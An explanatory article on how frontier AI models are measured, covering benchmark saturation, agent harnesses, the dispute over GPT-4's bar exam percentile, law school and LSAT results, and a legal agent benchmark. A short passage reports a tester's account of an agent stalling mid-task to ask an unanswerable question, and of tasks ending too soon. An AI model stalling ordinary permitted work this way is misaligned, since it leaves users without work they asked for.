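# What frontier multimodal models can and cannot do: bar exam scores, autonomous task planning and the share of code written by AI

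## What frontier multimodal models are and how their abilities are measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. The leading ones are multimodal, which means they take in more than text, usually images and often audio or video. The same model can draft contracts, read charts, write software and explain homework, so no single number can express how capable it is. Developers, journalists and policymakers still use single numbers, most often to describe how well a model does on professional exams, how long or difficult a task it can complete unaided, and how much code it writes.

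These claims took their familiar form in early 2023. In February GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, said that its assistant Copilot wrote on average 46% of its users' code. On March 14 the AI company OpenAI launched GPT-4 and said the model had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for US lawyers. Within weeks, programmers released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, programs in which a model split a goal into tasks and worked through them without further instructions. Both often got stuck, but they introduced the public to self-directed AI agents.

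### The leading models in late 2026

At the start of December 2026 the strongest models open to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, the company recommends it for the hardest technical work and the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday tasks.
- OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as the company's model for the hardest projects, next to GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work.
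- Google's Gemini 4 family includes Argon and the newer, generally stronger Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced on November 10 that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use Carbon.

Meta claimed in October that its new model family, Muse Wonder, also competes at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Elon Musk's xAI had not released its next model, Grok 4.8, as of December 6 (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). No newer model had displaced the three leaders by that date. *今週のAIニュース9選* (FORSMILE, 2026), a Japanese weekly digest of AI news, lists a Google voice model, Gemini 4 Live, among the week's releases, but no new flagship.

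### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece is. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. After "The judge granted the", a model might give "motion" a probability of 50%, "request" 10%, and tens of thousands of other tokens very little. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such steps. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

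p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Because the pick is partly random, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Careful evaluators therefore run a test more than once.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. They then train it to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and ratings of its own answers. In a multimodal model, another component converts pictures or sounds into numbers of the same form as those that represent text, and the model processes everything as one sequence. A user can upload a photograph of a chart and ask what it shows.

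Since late 2024, the leading models have also written out their reasoning before they answer. Each token gets a roughly fixed amount of computation, so a model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more. Writing also puts intermediate results into the text, where later steps can build on them. Developers train this ability on problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers.

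Users can usually choose how much of this working they pay for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes an "effort" setting that customers can raise for better results or lower for faster, cheaper ones. The price differences are large. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) asked OpenAI's new models, as he asks every new model, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. An Astra drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents one step up and 88.71 cents at the maximum. The bird and the bicycle were recognizable at every setting, and much of what the extra money bought was detail, such as layered feathers.

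A score therefore means little without its effort setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, reports the best scores the model achieved at any effort level. Anthropic mostly publishes results at the highest setting. Customers who run either company's models at a lower setting should expect weaker results.

### How a harness turns a model into an agent

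On its own, a model only produces output such as text. It cannot open a file or click a button. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and an agent is a model that runs in a loop inside such a harness:

1. The harness sends the model a goal and a description of the tools available, for example a web browser, a file editor or a command line.
2. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, in a fixed format.
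3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text and writes its next request. The loop runs until the model declares the task finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

A model can take in only so much text at once. OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, used to handle this limit by summarizing the session so far, but the summaries could leave out why an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an option that lets the model keep notes as it works and search the earlier text.

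A harness can also let one agent start others. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers that had early access to GPT-6 Astra, often ran 20 to 50 agents in parallel under one main agent. The main agent monitored the others and started and stopped them in waves. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

Evaluators always measure the model and the harness together. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks carried out on a computer, OpenAI reports 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic reports 68.1%, and Google DeepMind reports 63.3%. Differences in harness and settings probably caused this spread of almost five points, which is wider than many of the leads that companies advertise.

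### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It is useful as long as the models' scores differ enough to tell them apart. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the scores no longer do, as has happened with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The six models in OpenAI's comparison all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra look nearly equal on GPQA Diamond, where they are 3.4 points apart, but they are 43.2 points apart on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science.

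A single model release can saturate a benchmark. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI also tested both on a new version built from flaws of the preceding three months, where Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. A very hard benchmark leaves plenty of room for improvement but may not show which model is better. On SWE-sweep, a coding benchmark in Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 9.6% and GPT-6 Astra 9.5%.

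The choice of benchmark also decides which model looks best. These are some of the results that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming as an agent | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
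| OSWorld 2.1 (offline tasks, partial credit) | Operating a computer | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Chartography | Reading charts without tools | 73.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads on most rows of its own developer's comparison. OpenAI's comparison favors GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company put 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Willison, who works for neither company, wrote that the new Astra was not scoring quite as high as Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. Naming the leader for a given kind of work is safer than naming a best model overall.

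### Four kinds of figure

A published figure about a model's abilities is usually a test score, a rank among people, a rate of completed tasks or a measure of how much the model is used. Each supports a different conclusion, and treating one as another causes much confusion.

A test score is the share of questions answered correctly, or of points earned, under a stated rule. Examples are Fable 5.2's 73.4% on Chartography and a bar exam result in its original form, which for the Uniform Bar Exam is a number of points out of 400. A test score describes performance on the test's questions but does not show how well people do on them.

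A model's test score can be ranked against people's scores, usually as a percentile, which is the percentage of a stated group who scored lower. The claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10%" compared its score with those of human test takers. The same answers would get a different rank if the comparison group were different.

Some rankings compare models only with each other, not with people. The most common is the Elo rating, which comes from chess and is based on head-to-head comparisons. Elo ratings and scores can rank models differently even on the same tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 earned 66.1% of the points on a marking scheme and Opus 5.5 earned 61.2%. But Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about 52% of direct comparisons.

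A task completion rate is the share of attempts in which the model finished the job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to cut loading times across a web application. Such rates depend on what counts as finished and how many tries the model gets. On SRE-Bench, where the task is to work out a program's logic without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is relevant to users who can recognize a correct result, but those who have to rely on the first answer need the lower one.

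The time horizon is also a measure of task completion, although its unit is hours. Evaluators record which tasks a model completes and how long each takes a human expert. They fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. A ten-hour horizon therefore means that the model is predicted to complete half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours, though it may need far less time than the expert.

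Usage figures measure how much people rely on a model, regardless of the quality of the results. OpenAI's economists found that weekly requests to its advanced reasoning models, per active business user, rose 3.5 times between April and November 2026. Requests of all kinds rose only 1.4 times, according to FORSMILE, so part of the growth probably came from people switching from simpler models. The AI code share, the fraction of a body of code attributed to AI, is also a usage figure. It can rise because the models have improved, because a company has told its staff to use them, or because the models write more lines for the same job.

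### Why one good result does not predict the next

A model may do well on tasks that people find hard and badly on ones they find easy, whereas people who are excellent at advanced mathematics can usually manage a simple game. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that few mathematicians could solve outside their own specialty, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 tasks are small games without instructions, which ordinary players work out by trying things.

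The next model, GPT-6 Astra, closed the gap. It scored 97.6% and 99.9%, and on 96% of the game levels it needed fewer actions than the human baseline. OpenAI ran the games in its own harness, with two settings changed to match ordinary use more closely, so the harness may account for some of the improvement.

A more recent test also found uneven abilities. Willison quotes Theo Browne, who tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and asked it to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds. Browne found that it managed many subagents well on long tasks. But two hours into this one, it stopped to ask which of two file names an internal reviewer should use for its video clips, which Browne had no way to answer. This is one tester's experience with an early version. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) says others also reported unproductive loops and tasks that ended too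 soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

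## The bar exam score and the dispute over its percentile

In 2023, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam and ranked in the top 10% of test takers. The score is high enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, and later work has not overturned that. But the rank is accurate only in comparison with people who take the exam in February, most of whom have already failed it at least once.

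### Parts, scores and pass marks

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, or NCBE, is the nonprofit organization that writes the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE). Candidates spend 12 hours on it over two days. It has three parts:

- The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) consists of 200 multiple-choice questions on seven subjects, such as contracts, evidence and criminal law. It lasts six hours and counts for 50% of the total.
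- The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) consists of six essay questions of 30 minutes each and counts for 30%. Candidates have to spot the legal issues in a short set of facts and apply the rules from memory.
- The Multistate Performance Test (MPT) consists of two practical tasks of 90 minutes each and counts for 20%. Candidates receive a case file and a small library of legal sources from an imaginary state, and write a document such as a memo. The library contains all the law they need.

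Some versions of the exam's multiple-choice part are harder than others, so NCBE uses a process called equating to convert the number of correct answers into a scaled score out of 200 that is comparable across exam dates. A candidate needs fewer correct answers for a 150 on a hard version than on an easy one, so the score is not a percentage of correct answers.

The states and territories that use the exam grade the essays and practical tasks, usually on a six-point scale. NCBE then scales these marks to the multiple-choice scores, so that both halves of the exam have about the same average and the same spread. In its simplest form, the conversion is:

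scaled written score = M + S × (w − m) / s

Here w is the candidate's written mark, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of all the candidates' written marks. M and S are the average and standard deviation of their multiple-choice scores. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. A candidate's written score therefore depends partly on how well the other candidates wrote.

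The two halves are scored out of a combined 400 points, and a strong result on one part can make up for a weak one on another. Each state sets its own pass mark. The most common is 270, but Alabama and Minnesota require 260, New York and Illinois 266, and Arizona 273. Wisconsin, which began using the exam in July 2026, accepts transferred scores of 260 or higher, according to NCBE's *News & Resources*.

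### How GPT-4 took the exam

OpenAI's partners, rather than OpenAI itself, ran the exam and described it in Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, which first appeared as a draft in March 2023. The four authors' affiliations include two law schools, a Stanford research center and Casetext, a company that sold AI tools to lawyers. The partners used an early test version (alpha) of GPT-4 and gave it little help with how to answer.

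For the multiple-choice part, the researchers bought an official practice exam that NCBE had assembled from past questions. A program sent the questions to GPT-4 and graded its answers. The prompts told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices, and one version also asked for a justification. The researchers ran each combination of prompt and settings three times and averaged the results.

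GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly. ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model, got 49.2%, and random guessing would give 25%. Students using NCBE's practice platform averaged 68.0%. GPT-4 beat the students in five of the seven subjects, by a wide margin in contracts (88.1% to 70%) and narrowly in civil procedure (61.1% to 59%). It did worse than them in constitutional law (69.4% to 72%) and torts (64.9% to 71%), the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. On about 15% of the torts questions, it ranked the correct answer last of the four.

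The written questions came from the real July 2022 exam, with slight changes to the format. Human candidates get each question whole, but the researchers gave GPT-4 one subquestion at a time and reworded the essay subquestions as complete sentences, because the models wrote more detailed answers that way.

A law professor and a practicing attorney who co-wrote the paper graded the answers together, comparing them with "representative good answers," which are real candidates' answers that state bars publish as examples. Colleagues who saw selected samples gave them the same marks or higher. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays, with scores ranging from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence, and got 4.2 and 4.1 on the two practical tasks. Its worst errors included dividing the assets of an invalid trust incorrectly and misanalyzing the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule known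 to be hard for law students too.

The points add up as follows:

| Part | GPT-4's result | Points available | GPT-4's points | ChatGPT's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MBE) | 75.7% correct | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays (MEE) | 4.2 of 6 | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Practical tasks (MPT) | 4.2 of 6 | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | | 400 | 297 | 213 |

The total of 297 is 24 points above the highest pass mark in the country. But the written points are just GPT-4's share of the available marks (4.2/6 of 120 is 84, and 4.2/6 of 80 is 56), while a real candidate's marks would also be scaled as described above. GPT-4's written half would be worth more than the 140 points it received if the average candidate earned 3.5 from the same graders, and less if the average candidate earned 4.5.

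OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a total of 298, one point more, with 158 instead of 157 for the multiple-choice part. The report lists the same score for GPT-4 with and without image processing because the exam contains no images, so the result measures only the model's performance on text.

### Where the "top 10%" came from

OpenAI's report put GPT-4's score of 298 at about the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5's 213 at about the 10th. An appendix lists the score distributions used to calculate the percentiles for most of the other exams, but none for the bar exam. NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE.

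Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the origin of the figure. The closest thing to a source was a footnote in the early draft by Katz and colleagues, who had looked up GPT-4's score in a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration" and found that it approached the 90th percentile. The best-known charts of this kind came from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until it switched to the UBE in July 2019. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. The match is close, but OpenAI's report does not confirm that this chart was the source.

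By then the percentile had spread well beyond the footnote. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, announced that GPT-4 had scored 75% on the exam, above an average of 68%, and that this put it in the 90th percentile. Both percentages cover only the multiple-choice part, but the 90th percentile referred to the total score.

### One score, several ranks

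A percentile depends on the comparison group, so Martínez ranked GPT-4's 298 points in four of them:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

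States hold the exam in July and again in February. Many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were repeat takers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same 298 points beat a far larger share of candidates in February.

February and July test takers still differ in this way. NCBE (2026) estimates that about 71% of those who took the multiple-choice part in February 2026 were repeat takers, and the average scaled score that month was 131.2 out of 200. In July, about 24% were repeat takers and the average was 140.7, according to NCBE's announcement of September 2026.

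Martínez's second comparison used the Illinois chart for July 2018, the most recent July chart available. It placed GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile overall and slightly below the median on the written parts.

Even the July group includes people who have failed before. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time takers, for whom no chart exists. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The percentile of a score x is then:

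percentile = 100 × Φ((x − μ) / σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. First-time takers averaged 143.8 on the multiple-choice part, according to NCBE data. Martínez doubled this to get μ = 287.6 for the whole exam, since scaling gives the two halves about the same average. He calculated σ from New York's pass mark and the share of first-time takers who passed there, and his published percentiles imply that it is about 35 points. GPT-4's score is 10.4 points above the average, or 0.30 standard deviations, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

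This method combines a national average with New York's pass rate, so σ could be somewhat off, but this would change GPT-4's percentile only slightly. GPT-4 would be at about the 64th percentile with a σ of 30 points and at about the 60th with 40 points. An earlier version of the paper, Martínez (2023), put it at about the 63rd.

For the last comparison, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. They make up about 31% of first-time takers. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-time takers, including that 31%, so it beat 31 of every 69 who remained, or 45%. On the written parts alone, the same calculation puts GPT-4 at the 15th percentile of those who passed, if the graders' marks were right.

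The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group instead of the 45th, so later accounts could cite either number. The difference seems to come from the score used. Martínez's table of ranks puts a score of 300 at the 48th percentile, while his results section puts GPT-4's 298 at the 45th.

The same table shows how much a rank can change without any change in the answers:

| Score | February takers | July takers | First-time takers | Those who passed |
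|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 58th | 37th | 31st | 0th |
| 300 | 90th | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| 330 | 99th | 96th | 88th | 83rd |

A candidate who scores 300 points did better than 90% of one group of test takers but worse than half of the people who passed. A candidate with exactly 270 points is at the 0th percentile of those who passed, although she has qualified to practice in most UBE states. The choice of group matters less for very high scores. The four ranks span 42 percentile points for a score of 300 but only 16 for a score of 330.

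The right comparison group depends on the purpose. Most readers of "the top 10% of test takers" probably imagine an ordinary summer exam, and for that the 68th percentile is the closest figure. The comparison with people who passed is useful for judging GPT-4 against newly qualified lawyers. But Martínez points out that candidates gain little by scoring above the pass mark, unlike on the LSAT, where a higher score helps them get into a better law school. GPT-4's middling rank among people who passed may therefore partly reflect how hard those people chose to study.

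GPT-3.5's rank also fell in the new comparison, from OpenAI's estimate of the 10th percentile to about the 2nd among first-time takers. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Martínez calls impressive, was still about 60 percentile points, compared with 80 in OpenAI's version.

### How solid the score is

Martínez also tested whether GPT-4's multiple-choice score could be replicated. He repeated that part of the exam 50 times, using the original two prompts at five settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly on average, almost exactly the original 75.7%, and temperature made no significant difference.

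The wording of the prompt affected the model's accuracy. When Martínez wrote only "Please answer the following question" before each question, accuracy fell to 70.9%. When he added several example questions with explained answers, it rose to 79.5%. These results correspond to scaled scores of about 150 and 164, or the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers on this part of the exam.

He had more doubts about the written half, where the grading differed from a real exam in three ways:

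- Official graders use detailed guidelines for each question. Katz and colleagues reported no such guidelines and relied on the representative good answers. Maryland, the state whose answers they used, describes these as neither average nor necessarily perfect, and does not publish the marks they received.
- The two authors knew the law well but reported no training as bar exam graders. States that use the UBE have to train their graders and have them practice applying the same standards, as The Bar Examiner's *What Is the UBE?* explains.
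- Official graders mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them and compare their marks before they start. The authors knew that they were grading GPT-4. They showed blinded samples to other lawyers only afterward.

Small grading errors could change the rank considerably. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4 had scored nine points lower on the written half, its rank on that half among first-time takers would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th. By the same method, its rank on the whole exam would drop from the 62nd percentile to about the 52nd.

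But only a much larger error would turn the pass into a fail. With 157 points from the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 needed 113 from the written half to reach 270. Under the conversion that Katz and colleagues used, that requires an average mark of 3.4 out of 6, and GPT-4 was given 4.2. Martínez agrees that the grading would have to be wildly inaccurate to undermine the conclusion that GPT-4 passed.

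Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading. In the version they published in April 2024, they describe their marks as somewhat conservative and invite readers to judge the answers, which they posted online. They still report a score of 297. They list Martínez's paper in their references but do not discuss his percentiles in the main text. Neither they nor OpenAI appears to have published a separate reply to him.

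Both sets of percentiles are still in use. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study that trained smaller models on bar questions, uses Martínez's 68th and 45th. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), a study of engineering questions, repeats OpenAI's 90th, although it warns that the model may have memorized material. LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam*, a page on an AI results tracker, lists GPT-4's score as 0.900, which is the disputed percentile written as a fraction, although GPT-4 earned 74.5% of the points.

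### Newer models on bar questions

GPT-4 is the only model on the LLM Stats page. AI companies now mostly advertise their models with tests of programming, office work and other multistep tasks, and a full UBE result for a 2026 model is hard to find. Newer evidence covers either parts of the US exam or bar exams in other countries.

The models seem to have improved a great deal on US multiple-choice questions. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports a test of 200 such questions in which ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got between 88.5% and 93.5% right, compared with GPT-4's 75.7% on its practice exam. Descrybe sells a legal AI system and published the test to show that its own product did better, so its comparison with rivals needs independent confirmation. But it had little reason to make those rivals look good, so their high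 scores are more believable. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Essay results are more mixed. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models and 42 students answered essay questions from the Thai bar exam. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 20 out of 30, one point below the best student. The models averaged 13.1, about one point more than the students, and five of the eight scored no higher than the median student.

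The hardest Thai question for the models was about a partnership. A good answer had to separate the rules on how partners manage the business among themselves from the rules on what they owe to outsiders, and then apply the second set. Three models scored zero or one, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well, with a 9. The models did better than the students on the more mechanical questions.

*TW-LegalBench* (2026) tested models on two Taiwanese exams, one for lawyers and one for judges and prosecutors. Both use the same questions but weight the subjects differently. Five models reached the pass mark for lawyers, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B came close to the average score of the people admitted. None reached the pass mark for judges and prosecutors. The comparison with people is approximate because AI models graded the answers and the researchers left out a Chinese essay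 that human candidates must write.

The weakest results come from Japan, where legal experts graded the models' answers to essay questions from three years of the bar exam. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (April 2026), the average score was 25.6 out of 100, and no answer received the top grade. Giving the models the relevant statutes raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 30.4 to 37.1, but OpenAI's o3 stayed near 30. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so it is poor evidence about current ones.

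The studies differ in their models, languages, legal systems and graders, so their scores cannot be combined into a ranking. Together they suggest that the gap Martínez found between multiple-choice and written answers remained in the first half of 2026, although the best models were by then writing essays about as well as strong students in at least one country.

### What the NextGen exam changes

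The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination is replacing the exam that GPT-4 took. In July 2026, 2,640 people in ten US states and territories completed the first administration of the new exam, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). A technical failure at the exam site prevented another 647 people in Washington State from taking it. Thirteen more states will join in July 2027, and 52 states and territories will have begun using the new exam by July 2028.

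The new exam takes a day and a half, according to *The NextGen Bar Exam Is Here*, a page from Themis, which sells preparation courses. It tests legal knowledge and seven practical skills, including legal research, client counseling and negotiation. Future results should therefore cover more of what lawyers do than GPT-4's result did, though still under exam conditions.

The new scores will also be harder to compare with the old ones. Candidates receive a single score between 500 and 750, so a model's total will not be directly comparable with GPT-4's 297. There are no separate scores for sections or types of question, so researchers will no longer have official scores that show whether people do better than models on the written answers and worse on multiple choice.

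Percentiles will also need new comparison groups. The first NextGen candidates are a small group from ten jurisdictions. In the same month, 44,472 people took the multiple-choice part of the old exam in the 44 other states and territories that still use it.

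## What passing a law exam says about doing legal work

States use the bar exam to decide who may practice law, so it is natural to take GPT-4's pass as a sign that the model could do a lawyer's work. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person who passes the bar exam has the minimum competence to practice law.
2. The model passed the bar exam.
3. An exam score predicts the same things about a model as about a person.
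4. So the model has the minimum competence to practice law.

GPT-4's pass is well supported. The claim about people is roughly true, although states also check applicants' character and most require a law degree. New lawyers also usually start out under supervision. The exam also leaves out part of the job. AccessLex's *Raising the Bar* (2026) points out that the UBE tested legal writing only by having candidates draft their own documents. Lawyers who work with AI also need to judge whether an existing draft fits the law and the client's needs, and how to improve it.

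The claim that scores mean the same thing for models and people is much weaker. A two-day exam can indicate how well a person will do years of legal work because people who have the skills it tests usually have others it leaves out. Someone who can write a good essay on contract law from memory has normally spent three years reading cases. In that time she has also learned to look up a case, check that it is still good law and notice when two documents contradict each other. A model acquires its abilities from huge amounts of text and from practice on problems with checkable answers, so we can't tell from its exam score whether it also has the untested skills.

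In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue that AI benchmarks in law give information only about the tasks they include. In one of their examples, taken from medicine, an AI system for reading chest X-rays scored 0.87 at detecting a collapsed lung, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.77 among patients whose condition was life-threatening and had not yet been treated with a chest drain. A hospital that knew only the overall score would have overestimated how well the system worked for the patients most endangered by its mistakes.

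### Law school exams

People who do well on the bar exam also tend to have good law school grades, but Barros and colleagues, writing in the *Stetson Business Law Review*, found that GPT-4 did relatively well on many bar questions and very poorly on some types of law school exam. They suggest that its bar result was due more to how bar questions are designed than to the model's ability.

Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have followed newer models over several semesters. They give a model their own final exams and grade its answers on the same curve as their students' answers, so each grade is a rank within a real class. Their first subject, GPT-4 Turbo, would have received grades between B+ and D. In spring 2025 they tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which earned the first A+s, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025).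 In spring 2026 they tested GPT-5.5 at a higher effort setting, "xhigh." The two reasoning models' grades were:

| Model | A+ | A or A− | B+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (spring 2025) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Both o3 and GPT-5.5 would have been strong law students. But according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, Blair-Stanek, Tobin and their co-authors concluded that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse, despite being a better model with more computation. They suggest that AI performance on law exams may have plateaued, and that results on other legal benchmarks show the same pattern.

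Part of their case is that o3's second-lowest grade resulted from human error and its lowest, the B in administrative law, from a change in the law. For forty years, a Supreme Court precedent called *Chevron* had required courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled it in June 2024, after o3's training data ended. A student would have heard about the change in class. A model that works from memory will make this kind of mistake again whenever the law changes, unless it can look up the current rules.

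The evidence for the plateau hypothesis is weak. The professors warn that the result may be noise in a small sample, and they plan to repeat the experiment. The comparison also depends on which grades are counted, since o3 earned more A+s but GPT-5.5 got seven of its eight grades in the A range, against five for o3. A grading curve that ends at A+ also leaves little room to show improvement once a model is near the top of the class. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.5, and their results on longer legal tasks, described below, have kept rising.

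### A perfect score on the LSAT

Applicants to law school take the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which requires no knowledge of law. Its multiple-choice questions cover logical reasoning and reading comprehension, and the top score is 180. The median among students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. GPT-4 scored 163 in 2023.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models the official 77-question LSAT from April 2025. Every model's training data ended before that date, so none could have memorized the test. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, answered every question correctly when the prompt just asked for the answer. DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, did the same under two different prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each missed one question under the simple prompt, which still converts to 180, the maximum score.

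Even these models need some luck to finish a test without an error. Kimi K2 Thinking missed one question when Ku told it to answer as an expert LSAT instructor, and three when he told it to reply with a single letter. But the five best models were reliably close to perfect, correctly answering between 97.2% and 98.8% of 1,037 questions from ten older tests.

Ku also switched off the written reasoning in the two models that allow it. GPT-5's accuracy on the official test fell from 98.7% to 93.5%, and Claude Opus 4's from 98.7% to 90.9%. Most of the lost points were in logical reasoning. Written reasoning can still be poor, however. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning produced text in the same style but got only slightly more than half the questions right.

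The LSAT is the strongest single predictor of people's first-year law school grades, according to the studies Ku cites. If the same were true for models, one that scored 180 should do very well in law school. The Maryland grades roughly fit that prediction, although the professors tested different models from Ku's. One exam score may therefore be a fair guide to another, at least for the newer reasoning models. But the LSAT is entirely multiple choice, and Ku cautions that models may perform quite differently when they have to write out a legal argument.

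### The Legal Agent Benchmark

Lawyers often have to turn a vague request and a folder of documents into a finished piece of work, and are rarely paid to answer single questions. In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released a test of this kind of work called the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). It has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice. According to *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), Harvey started from real client matters and broke them into the jobs that a junior lawyer would get.

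One task concerns the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. Some of the company's contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which give the other party new rights if the company is sold. The agent must find these clauses, assess the risk to the deal and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. Its instructions are written the way a partner would write to an associate. The folder holds eight important contracts, along with other papers that may or may not be relevant.

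Experts wrote a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each task. The list for this task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. An easy criterion is whether the memo notes that one license would stop being exclusive after the sale. Harder ones require the memo to add up the financial exposure and reconcile definitions that differ between contracts.

A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Harvey calls this all-pass grading and argues that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal has closed.

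The rule makes small errors very costly. If a model satisfies each criterion with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another, its chance of passing a task with n criteria is:

P(pass) = pⁿ

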